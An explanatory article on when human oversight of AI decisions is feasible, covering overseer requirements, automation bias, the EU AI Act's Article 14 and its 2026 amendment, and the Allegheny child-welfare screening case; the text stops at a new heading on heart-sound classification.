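# When human oversight of AI decisions is feasible and when it is not: embedded, autonomous and opaque systems

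## What human oversight requires and what can make it impossible

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), assigned people monitor an AI system in use and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. Examples include a radiologist correcting a software-drafted report and a safety officer taking the same software out of service after a run of missed findings. Legislators and companies rely heavily on human oversight, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. Doubts about such oversight predate AI. Psychologists have studied how people monitor instruments since the 1940s, and by the early 1980s engineers were discussing what an operator can still do when an automated plant malfunctions.

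Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller (2025) argue in *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*, an editorial on AI in the life sciences, that large neural networks and generative AI have become complex enough to undermine human understanding and decision-making. They say complete oversight may no longer be viable in certain contexts. Instead, they propose strategic interventions built on collaboration between people and AI and on principles of trustworthy design, which they expect to preserve accountability and safety. They also discuss explainable AI (methods for showing why a system produced an output), keeping a person in the loop, and regulation, and acknowledge that all of these have limits. Whether complete oversight is still possible in a particular hospital or bank depends on what the person overseeing the AI would need.

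### Monitoring, intervention and the harm prevented

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so signing off on every decision achieves nothing if the same people would have come to the same harm without it. Because oversight is deliberate, a bystander who happens to spot an error does not count as an overseer. An employer has to name the overseers, train them and give them a place in the organisation.

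Human overseers can reduce harm in several ways, some harder than others. The easiest is to take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Detecting a wrong output and overriding it is harder. The hardest is to trust the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, reliably enough that the person and system together do better than either alone. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, lists the belief that such combinations simply work better as a common mistake about oversight.

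Some software examines head scans for bleeding, marks suspect regions and attaches a probability. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring such software as picking up a signal. The radiologist needs to have the original scan beside the marked regions before the patient goes home. The radiologist then has to notice the sign of trouble, which can be easy to miss on a crowded screen, and interpret it correctly, for instance by knowing that the software does poorly on patients unlike those in its training data. To intervene, the overseer needs authority, skill and willingness, and there must be an intervention that works in the circumstances without unacceptable drawbacks. A radiologist who is allowed to correct any report has little practical ability to do so if each correction must be justified in writing while forty scans are waiting.

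Correcting one patient's report is case-by-case review, in which a person checks each output before or as it takes effect. Much oversight is system-level, in which people watch results over many cases and change, restrict or withdraw the system. It includes what Gaube and colleagues call the systemic layer, where developers follow the software's results over many tasks and retrain or redesign it, and the compliance layer, where an officer enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital committee might limit the scan software to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead might suspend it. Some faults, such as unequal error rates between groups, show up only at this level. But the figures take days or weeks to gather, and by then the scans they are based on have already been read.

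Some sources define oversight more narrowly. The European Data Protection Supervisor focuses on real-time oversight, because only then can an operator stop an output before it takes effect. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach, calling operational measures taken before or during use "control" and reserving "oversight" for later review and for governance. A system too fast for anyone to check case by case can still be under human oversight by the broad definition, but not by a strictly real-time one, however carefully people study its results.

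### What the overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an individual overseer is effective if and only if he or she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button gives this power to the operator of a factory robot. For a program that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions officer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. Institutions can also set up oversight that lacks causal power, much like a broken stop button. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but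 according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to tell that a risk is imminent, which action would avert it, and what else that action would do. Sterz and colleagues require the overseer to know enough to reduce the risk, not to have complete knowledge.

Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. An overseer can lose it through lack of sleep, or if watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Finally, fitting intentions mean that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A personnel manager who must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfair rankings may find that these duties conflict.

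On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An institution that names someone as overseer without giving them the power or the knowledge therefore has no good reason to blame them afterwards, though Gaube and colleagues note that individual overseers do end up as scapegoats for designers and organisations. The account's weak point is that its definitions of causal power and epistemic access both depend on the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues leave the word vague on purpose, because a factory robot and an admissions program require different degrees of each, and they don't specify how much is enough in a given setting. A regulator can therefore use their conditions to identify oversight that cannot work, but needs more than these conditions to certify oversight that does.

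### Three obstacles

An employer can replace a tired or unwilling overseer. Other obstacles come with the system, and a change of staff does not remove them.

An embedded component is an AI part that runs inside a larger product or program, often without users noticing. For example, a phone's camera software smooths the faces in every picture, and the owner takes the result for what the lens recorded. Users then lack the most basic form of epistemic access, because they cannot check an output they don't know exists. Nobody has assigned an overseer either, so the arrangement does not meet the definition of oversight. An example from older automation is MCAS, a system on the Boeing 737 MAX that adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser automatically and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, limited transparency and inadequate training left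 pilots struggling to override it, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Disclosure and training can remove much of this obstacle, provided that the product also has a way to switch the component off.

Autonomous systems, which act without a person approving each action, are hard to oversee because people may lack the causal power to change what they do. A bank's fraud program, for example, declines a card before any employee has heard of the purchase. The staff may understand the program and still be unable to prevent the refusal. They can reverse it, however, and reversal counts as causal power if it comes before serious harm. Oversight is impossible when an action is both immediate and irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a request for approval after such an action only notifies the person and gives them no control.

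A system is opaque when a person cannot perceive or follow the grounds for its output well enough to check that output. A telephone bank might identify callers by features of the voice that no clerk can hear. The clerk knows that the system exists, sees its result and has the power to refuse the caller, but cannot tell whether the result is right. As with the embedded component, epistemic access fails, but at a later point, because the person receives the information and cannot interpret it. Gaube and colleagues find that software-generated explanations guarantee neither real understanding nor reliable intervention. Often, however, the clerk does not need the grounds, because a security question can test the same conclusion independently. Opacity prevents case-by-case review only where no such independent check exists or where it comes too late.

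A single product can combine all of these features, and addressing only one may then achieve little. For example, telling users about a hidden component does not help them much if it acts in milliseconds.

### Time and workload

Two sums show whether case-by-case review is possible at all. The figures in both are invented for illustration.

The time an overseer needs to notice a problem, judge it and act on it must be shorter than the time to harm:

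time to notice + time to judge + time to act < time to harm

Suppose a driverless forklift turns towards a worker and will reach him in 4 seconds. A supervisor at a screen needs 1.5 seconds to notice, 2 seconds to judge whether the forklift will stop by itself, and 1 second to press the button and bring it to a halt. The total is 4.5 seconds, which is half a second too long. An alarm that cuts the time to notice to 0.5 seconds reduces the total to 3.5 seconds, just fast enough to prevent the collision. Halving the forklift's speed helps far more, because it doubles the time available to 8 seconds.

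The figure of 2 seconds for judgment is generous, because it is based on a supervisor who was already following events. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on the control of industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who is called from other work by an alarm has had no such preparation and must act quickly on minimal information.

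The other sum concerns volume. The number of decisions per day, multiplied by the minutes that a proper check takes, must fit within the hours of the reviewers:

decisions per day × minutes per check ≤ reviewers × minutes each can spend on checking

If a benefits office's software made 2,000 decisions a day and each took 3 minutes to check, checking them all would take 100 hours. Eight reviewers with 6 usable hours each could check 960, a little under half. To check all 2,000, the office would need 17 reviewers, or the eight would have to cut each check to about 86 seconds.

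It could also check a sample. Reviewing a random tenth of the decisions takes 10 hours, which is work for two people. But if 1% of the decisions are wrong, or 20 a day, the sample will contain about two of them and the other 18 will take effect. Sampling therefore protects claimants poorly as case-by-case review, but it works fairly well as system-level oversight because it lets reviewers estimate the error rate. After 20 working days, they will have examined 4,000 decisions and seen about 40 errors.

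A better way to select cases for human review is to send people the doubtful ones. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the program proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a probability fixed in advance. If the set holds a single answer, the decision goes through automatically; if it holds several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, limiting the person to the proposed answers made the joint decisions more accurate. The remaining danger is that the program proposes a single wrong answer, which no reviewer sees.

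### Why people miss errors they could have caught

Oversight can fail even when reviewers have enough time, because they do not always use it to check the machine's decisions. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It leads people to act on mistaken recommendations and also to do nothing when the machine gives no alert. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces the distinction between these two errors to research from the 1990s. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a simulated test in which expertise reduced automation bias among radiologists but did not eliminate it.

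Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is most likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational for reviewers to attend to other tasks, so laziness is a poor explanation. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit becomes what psychologists call learned carelessness. The European Data Protection Supervisor concludes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were already deciding by itself. Having reviewers reach their own view before they see the system's recommendation seems a sensible countermeasure, but it lengthens every check, and the benefits office above had no time to spare.

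Attention also fades with time. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their airborne radar. In his experiments, people detected markedly fewer occasional targets after the first half hour of watching. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline Mackworth found, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

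Researchers still disagree about what exactly declines. Observers may become worse at telling targets from other events, demand stronger evidence before reporting one, or stop looking. More troubling for AI is the finding that observers catch a smaller share of targets when targets are rarer. It comes from a 1960s experiment in which observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained a larger disk. An AI system that errs once in a thousand outputs has an error rate far below that range, and improving the system makes its remaining errors harder for reviewers to find.

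Bainbridge concluded from the early vigilance studies that nobody can effectively monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm must do it. Somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. She remarked that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's best-known point is that skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring an automatic process may now be inexperienced at running it by hand. Yet operators have to take over when something is wrong with the process, which is when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge recorded a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on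 a simulator, but conceded that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators intervene least often.

Bainbridge also argued that if a computer decides faster than a person, weighing more factors by more exact criteria, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, the monitor has no adequate standard to judge by and has been given "an impossible task". This argument is very hard to answer for single decisions made on the spot. It is weaker once outcomes are known, because people who could never have made the predictions themselves can still count how often they came true.

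### What can take the place of supervision

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that participants in a 2025 seminar saw human oversight as the last layer of risk reduction, closely dependent on other safeguards. Where human oversight is missing, those other safeguards have to make up for it.

Operational testing means testing a complete system, with its ordinary users, in conditions like those in which it will work. It differs from measuring a program's accuracy on stored data because testers also examine the users and their habits. ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI* (2024) reports that participants in a workshop on the operational testing of AI named lack of consideration for the human element as the greatest challenge. If an organisation relies on reviewers, testers can plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. *How to Test for Compliance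 with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts such empirical evaluation, which is expensive, with simple checklists, which can confirm that a reviewer exists but not whether the reviewer finds errors.

An acceptance criterion is a measurable condition, set before testing, that a system must meet before it may be used. For example, the scan software might have to flag at least 485 of 500 scans with confirmed bleeding, all taken from this hospital's own patients. A buyer who sets the number after seeing the results can choose one the product already meets. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, lists the criteria, the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance as parts of the expected test plan. A passing result holds only for the system's operating conditions, which are the stated places, users, inputs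 and circumstances for which it has been tested and approved.

Built-in limits are restrictions inside the system that hold without anyone watching. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injector pumps, which run too fast for human supervision, so engineers keep them safe by programming the permitted range in advance. This method requires designers to describe every relevant situation beforehand, and it fails when the context changes or the system's scope of action is open. Looser limits can still help. A program that assesses welfare claims can stop and call an official when income records conflict, and narrow permissions limit the damage a program can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends bounded permissions to keep consequential activity within limits that people can assess. Stopping is not always safe, however. An aircraft in flight cannot simply switch itself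 off, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing a system's actions requires a clearly defined safe state to return to.

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring a system's performance and recording incidents once it is in use. It can catch problems that testing missed, including the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or customers come to differ from those in the training data. It provides the data for system-level oversight, but it protects people only if someone with authority acts on that data.

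These measures work best in combination. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of one AI company's safety argument, observes that aviation, nuclear power and medical devices never rely on product testing alone. Testing is particularly weak for flexible software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions open to an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, and concludes that people must supervise agents as they run. Supervision can fill this gap in testing only if people can keep up with the agents.

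The remaining option is not to use the system, or to use it only for tasks where its errors do little harm and can be reversed. Bainbridge wrote that plants that can fail within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

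## The European Union's rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices and regulates in detail the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. It does not bind anyone yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed its first duties to 2 December 2027. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific oversight rules, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*.

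A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, including parts of education, hiring, credit scoring and public administration. The products are those already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. Having a person check a system's outputs does not change its class. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. A bank therefore cannot take its credit scoring out of the high-risk class by having a clerk sign every decision.

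### The five paragraphs of Article 14

The amendment left the wording of Article 14 as it was in 2024. In paragraph 1, the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the current text, requires systems to be designed with suitable interface tools so that people can effectively oversee them for as long as they are in use. This duty falls on the provider, the company or public body that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That is stricter than the Act's general rule on staff training, which since July has required employers only to support their staff's knowledge of AI, not to guarantee any particular level.

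The provider supplies most of the information an overseer needs, while the deployer supplies the authority and the working hours. Oversight can fail when the deployer's staffing doesn't match the provider's assumptions. For example, a provider may write instructions assuming that overseers have ten minutes per case, but a bank using the system may employ only enough staff to spend two minutes on each.

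Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This covers risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system "when technically feasible", specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. More autonomy calls for stronger measures, although it often makes oversight difficult. *Recital 73*, in the Act's explanatory preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), adds that human oversight measures should, where appropriate, include built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override.

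Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, using the interpretation tools available;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

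The item on automation bias is the weakest because it requires only awareness. Urging people to pay attention did not help the observers in the vigilance experiments, and a warning about automation bias may not help a loan officer either. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and working context cause the bias. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself.

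Paragraph 5 applies to remote biometric identification, for example by cameras that compare faces in a railway station with a database of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each reviewer confirms 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 1% of them. If the second reviewer always follows the first one's verdict, the figure stays at 10%. Real pairs will fall between these figures, because a strong resemblance can mislead both reviewers.

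Much therefore depends on what "separately" requires, and under Recital 73 it requires little. The two reviewers may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record both checks. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to a person losing their liberty, the rule does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

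### How the Act reaches AI inside products

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) distinguish AI systems that are regulated products from AI systems that serve as a safety component of one. Article 14 covers both kinds if the product requires third-party assessment before sale. It covers any other AI system inside a product only if the system's use is listed in Annex III.

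The July amendment changed the definition of a safety component, though less than its preamble suggests. As in the 2024 definition, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. The European Parliament and Council added that a component has a safety function only where its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or mitigate such risks. A new paragraph excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, but the next paragraph brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A provider's description can therefore determine whether a component has a safety function, but not whether its failure would endanger health and safety.

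The amendment went further for machinery, to which Article 14 no longer applies directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the EU's machinery regulation that reflect those of the AI Act and give a consistent level of protection. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. An AI-controlled brake on a factory press will therefore fall under machinery law, while a similar brake on a passenger lift remains under the AI Act.

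### Three systems under Article 14

The following systems are invented, but a manufacturer could plausibly sell any of them.

A hospital buys bedside monitors in which a small AI program silences alarms that it classifies as false. The nurses do not know the program exists. The maker advertises quieter wards, so the program's stated purpose is convenience. But a patient may die if it silences a true alarm, so it is a safety component under the second half of the definition.

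Article 14 then requires the maker to ensure that overseers can monitor the program. But it is worded as if the overseer will have an output to look at. This program's dangerous errors are alarms it wrongly silences, and a nurse cannot override an alarm that never sounded. The maker could show each silenced alarm on the screen, which would restore some oversight but also some of the distraction that the hospital bought the program to remove. It could also give the ward a list to review at the end of each shift, which would reveal a bad pattern, but too late to help a patient whose heart had stopped earlier in the shift. Article 14 does not specify which of these measures is enough.

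The second system controls the brake of a passenger lift and applies it within a tenth of a second if the car starts to move with its doors open. A technician in a control room oversees 300 such lifts. If the system brakes needlessly, the technician can check the sensors and release the brake, delaying the passengers by a few minutes. If it fails to brake, a passenger may be crushed before the technician notices.

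The lift also has an emergency stop, which halts the car in a safe state and so appears to satisfy the last item in paragraph 4, but it does not help with the error that matters most. A mechanical catch protects the passenger from that error by gripping the rail whatever the software does. The technician can still exercise system-level oversight by taking a lift out of service when its logs show the brake responding more slowly each week. This oversight takes place during the period of use, as paragraph 1 requires.

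In the third case, a bank's neural network scores loan applicants from thousands of details of their past spending. A loan officer sees only a score from 0 to 100 and can take as long as needed to consider it. Paragraph 4 requires that the officer can "correctly interpret" the score. On a lenient reading, the officer must know, for example, that 8 in 100 past applicants with a score of 62 failed to repay, which the bank can teach in an afternoon. On a stricter reading, the officer must know why this applicant scored 62, which possibly nobody knows.

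The reference to available interpretation tools favours the undemanding reading, since a provider cannot supply a tool that does not exist. But an officer who knows only what the scores mean on average has no basis for deciding which ones to override. The officer can independently check an applicant's income using payslips and bank statements, but these cannot confirm any pattern the network has found in the spending data. Later results help only in part, because the bank will learn which of its borrowers default but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

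### Whether a provider may answer that oversight is unfeasible

Article 14 gives the lift maker little support for a flat refusal. The words "when technically feasible" qualify only the measures that a provider builds into the system. If none can be built in, the provider must still identify measures for the deployer, because paragraph 3 allows only these two kinds of measure. The lift maker can make more use of the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" by arguing that one of the abilities listed in paragraph 4 would achieve nothing in a lift. But that phrase applies to the list, and the basic duty in paragraph 1 has no exception.

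A provider has a better chance with a more limited answer, that nobody can intervene in real time but people can oversee the system in other ways. Paragraph 1 does not require a person to see every output or to be able to stop each one. The committee drafting a European standard on oversight apparently expects providers to give this answer. The table of contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, lists a clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", next to clauses on reaction time and overload. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring.

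A draft standard cannot settle what the law means. The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 paper focuses on real-time oversight. A court that read Article 14 the same way would have to conclude that the lift controller could not comply.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, found that the Act, then still a proposal, offered little guidance on how to make oversight effective and did not define developers' obligations clearly enough. That vagueness gives providers room to choose weak measures and leaves careful providers unsure whether good ones will satisfy a regulator.

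Under the Act's rules on risk, set out in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the risk remaining after all measures must be acceptable. If neither design nor any form of oversight can achieve that, the provider may not sell the system. Bainbridge reached the same conclusion about plants that can fail within seconds. However, Article 9 does not define "acceptable", and for most of the uses in Annex III the provider assesses its own compliance, with no outside body involved.

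Since July, the Commission has also been able to limit particular requirements of the AI Act, including Article 14, but only for AI in products whose own safety law gives equivalent or higher protection. It must specify where this is the case by 2 August 2027. For example, it could narrow the oversight duty for lifts if it decided that lift law already protected passengers equally well through tested brakes and mechanical catches, but a lift maker could not make that decision itself.

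### The Act's testing route

Article 9 also contains the Act's closest equivalent to an acceptance criterion. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, providers must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit its intended purpose. Testing in real-world conditions is optional. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. Mitigation and control measures address the risks that remain. Providers must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

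For the lift controller, such a test could be demanding. Suppose the maker decides beforehand that the controller may miss at most 1 dangerous movement in 10,000. If its true miss rate were exactly that, the probability of its passing *n* independent trials without a single miss would be

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

A maker who runs about 30,000 trials without a miss can be fairly confident that the true miss rate is below the limit, because a rate at the limit would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. A test rig that simulates one movement every ten seconds would need about three and a half days to run that many trials. No control-room technician could provide comparable evidence of catching such failures. But the result holds only for the kinds of movement that the rig reproduces, and these may not include movements with a worn cable or in a flooded shaft.

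The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and the lift's mechanical catch is an example of a fail-safe. It does not set a figure for accuracy, and no single figure could suit both lifts and loans. A declared figure can also mislead, because the bank's scoring network could be right about 90% of applicants overall but much less often about people who have recently moved to the country.

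The European Commission's *Article 72* covers post-deployment monitoring. Providers must systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and use them to check that it still complies. Some of these data have to come from deployers. If a hospital's monitors are not designed to record silenced alarms, the hospital cannot send those records to the provider, and the provider's monitoring will miss them. The July amendment withdrew the Commission's power to impose a binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

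These requirements apply together with Article 14. A provider whose system passes every test must still make sure that people can oversee it, and cannot excuse poor test results on the grounds that the deployer has human reviewers.

### Testing whether oversight works

Proving compliance with Article 14 is harder than proving that a brake works, because the thing to be tested includes a person. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe this difficulty in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*. An auditor could turn Article 14 into a checklist, asking whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias or whether there is a stop button. The hospital and the lift company could easily meet both requirements. Such a list also has no natural end, since it could go on to specify the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

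In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed wrong outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode decisions accurately. In 2021, Ben Green urged government agencies to show such evidence before relying on human oversight. Experiments can also compare explanations or working conditions to see which help. But experiments need people trained in research methods, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them, or whether to do so after a software update or a change of staff.

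A rough calculation shows how much work the bank would need to do to measure how often its loan officers catch wrong scores. Suppose 1% of scores are seriously wrong and a proper check takes 10 minutes. To observe the officers facing 60 wrong scores, the bank would need 6,000 applications and 1,000 hours of work. If they caught 48 of the 60, or 80%, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 88%. Planting errors in one application out of ten would reduce the work to 100 hours. But people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so officers who catch 80% of errors in such a test will probably catch a smaller share in ordinary work.

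Some requirements also lack an agreed right answer to test against. A tester can plant a miscalculated income, but to plant an unfair refusal, the tester must first choose among conflicting definitions of fairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications written afterwards. Small firms without a compliance department would remain unsure whether they comply, and some might not adopt AI at all.

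They suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment only when it gives no clear result. This keeps costs down, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. It would be better to base the decision to run an experiment on how severe the possible harm is. The silenced alarms would then warrant an experiment even if the hospital's paperwork were perfect.

### Standards and dates

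Companies will look to technical standards to learn what oversight is enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a product that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements once the EU's Official Journal has listed that standard. Guidance from national authorities, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, does not create this presumption.

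Part 1 of the standard, EN 18229-1, was originally going to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute. The drafting committee has since moved human oversight to Part 3. The version of Part 1 that went out for comment in May 2026, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. DIN published the German edition of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a list from the Luxembourg government, shows all three parts as still under development.

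Besides the clause on infeasible intervention, the draft of Part 3 has one on testing for automation bias, so the finished standard may require more than the awareness mentioned in Article 14. For biometric identification, it also has a clause on keeping the reviewers independent of each other, where Recital 73 requires little. The standard may be published quickly, because the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) have decided as an exceptional measure that AI standards can skip the final vote if the outcome of the comment stage is positive. If the vote is skipped, comments received at that stage have to wait for the next version, which is a real drawback for a standard on such an unsettled subject.

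Late standards were also a main reason for the postponement. The high-risk requirements, including Articles 9, 14 and 15, will now apply as follows:

| Systems | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for the uses in Annex III, such as the credit score | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as the alarm filter and the lift brake | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

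Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The amendment applies this exemption to types and models, so one unit sold in time exempts later units of the same design. A lift maker that sells the first of its AI-controlled brakes in July 2028 can keep selling that model for years without meeting Article 14, as long as the design does not change significantly. For high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

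## Reviewers who caught a faulty score and reviewers who did not

Article 14 is based on the assumption that a competent person who can see an AI system's output, and has the time and authority to reject it, will catch enough errors to make a difference. Two studies of systems that went wrong let us check this assumption. In one, child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania received some miscalculated risk scores and largely compensated for the errors. In the other, physicians classified heart sounds with an AI that became less and less reliable, and most reported no change even when asked.

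### Miscalculated risk scores in Allegheny County

When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, a screener decides whether the county should investigate the family. In August 2016 the county gave its screeners a statistical tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses hundreds of items from public records into a score from 1 to 20. One of its models estimates the probability that a child will be removed from the home, and another the probability that someone will call about the child again. The screener sees the highest score either model gives any child on the call. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

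The county later discovered that some scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, trace the fault mainly to database queries that returned zeros instead of real values, so a family with a long record could look as if it had none. Most displayed scores were still equal or close to the correct ones. The researchers recalculated each score and compared it with the one the screener had seen. They excluded calls the county must investigate by law, such as those about sexual abuse, and calls about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 calls from the tool's first 17 months in which a screener had seen a score and had a real choice about whether to investigate.

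Screeners treated calls with the same displayed score differently depending on whether the score was correct, so they were not simply following it. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because more than half of the families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, against 15% of the others. Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, screeners sent about the same share for investigation even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

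The reviewers were less good at discounting scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all calls with the mandatory label to be investigated, and 57% of the calls given that label by mistake. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear difference in how reviewers treated overstated and correct scores.

Two years later, the same three researchers reanalysed the data in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) and reached a more cautious conclusion. They point out that the fault did not affect calls at random. Underscored calls had about 70% higher odds of being investigated than correctly scored calls with the same true score. If the screeners had only been correcting the displayed score, the odds should have been equal. The screeners were probably responding to signs of danger in these families that even the correct score missed.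 The study therefore gives good evidence that screeners did not follow the score blindly, but much less evidence that they could tell when it was wrong.

The reanalysis also found a hint of automation bias. In 41 calls the tool showed the mandatory label by mistake, and screeners sent these for investigation more often than similar calls without the label. The families in these calls were then less likely to need services. With so few calls, the difference did not reach the researchers' threshold for significance. The finding is consistent with the lower rate of 57% in the first paper, which compared wrongly labelled calls with correctly labelled ones. Screeners may have been more likely to investigate when they saw a wrong label than when they saw none, but less likely than when they saw a correct one.

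The screeners had other evidence. They had heard the call, and they had time to look up the family in the original records, which still held the correct history when the tool read zeros. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well, a worry Bainbridge also recorded about automated plants. The tool gave no reasons and displayed none of its inputs. Displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded screeners that they no longer needed to open the records.

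### Heart sounds and an AI that got worse

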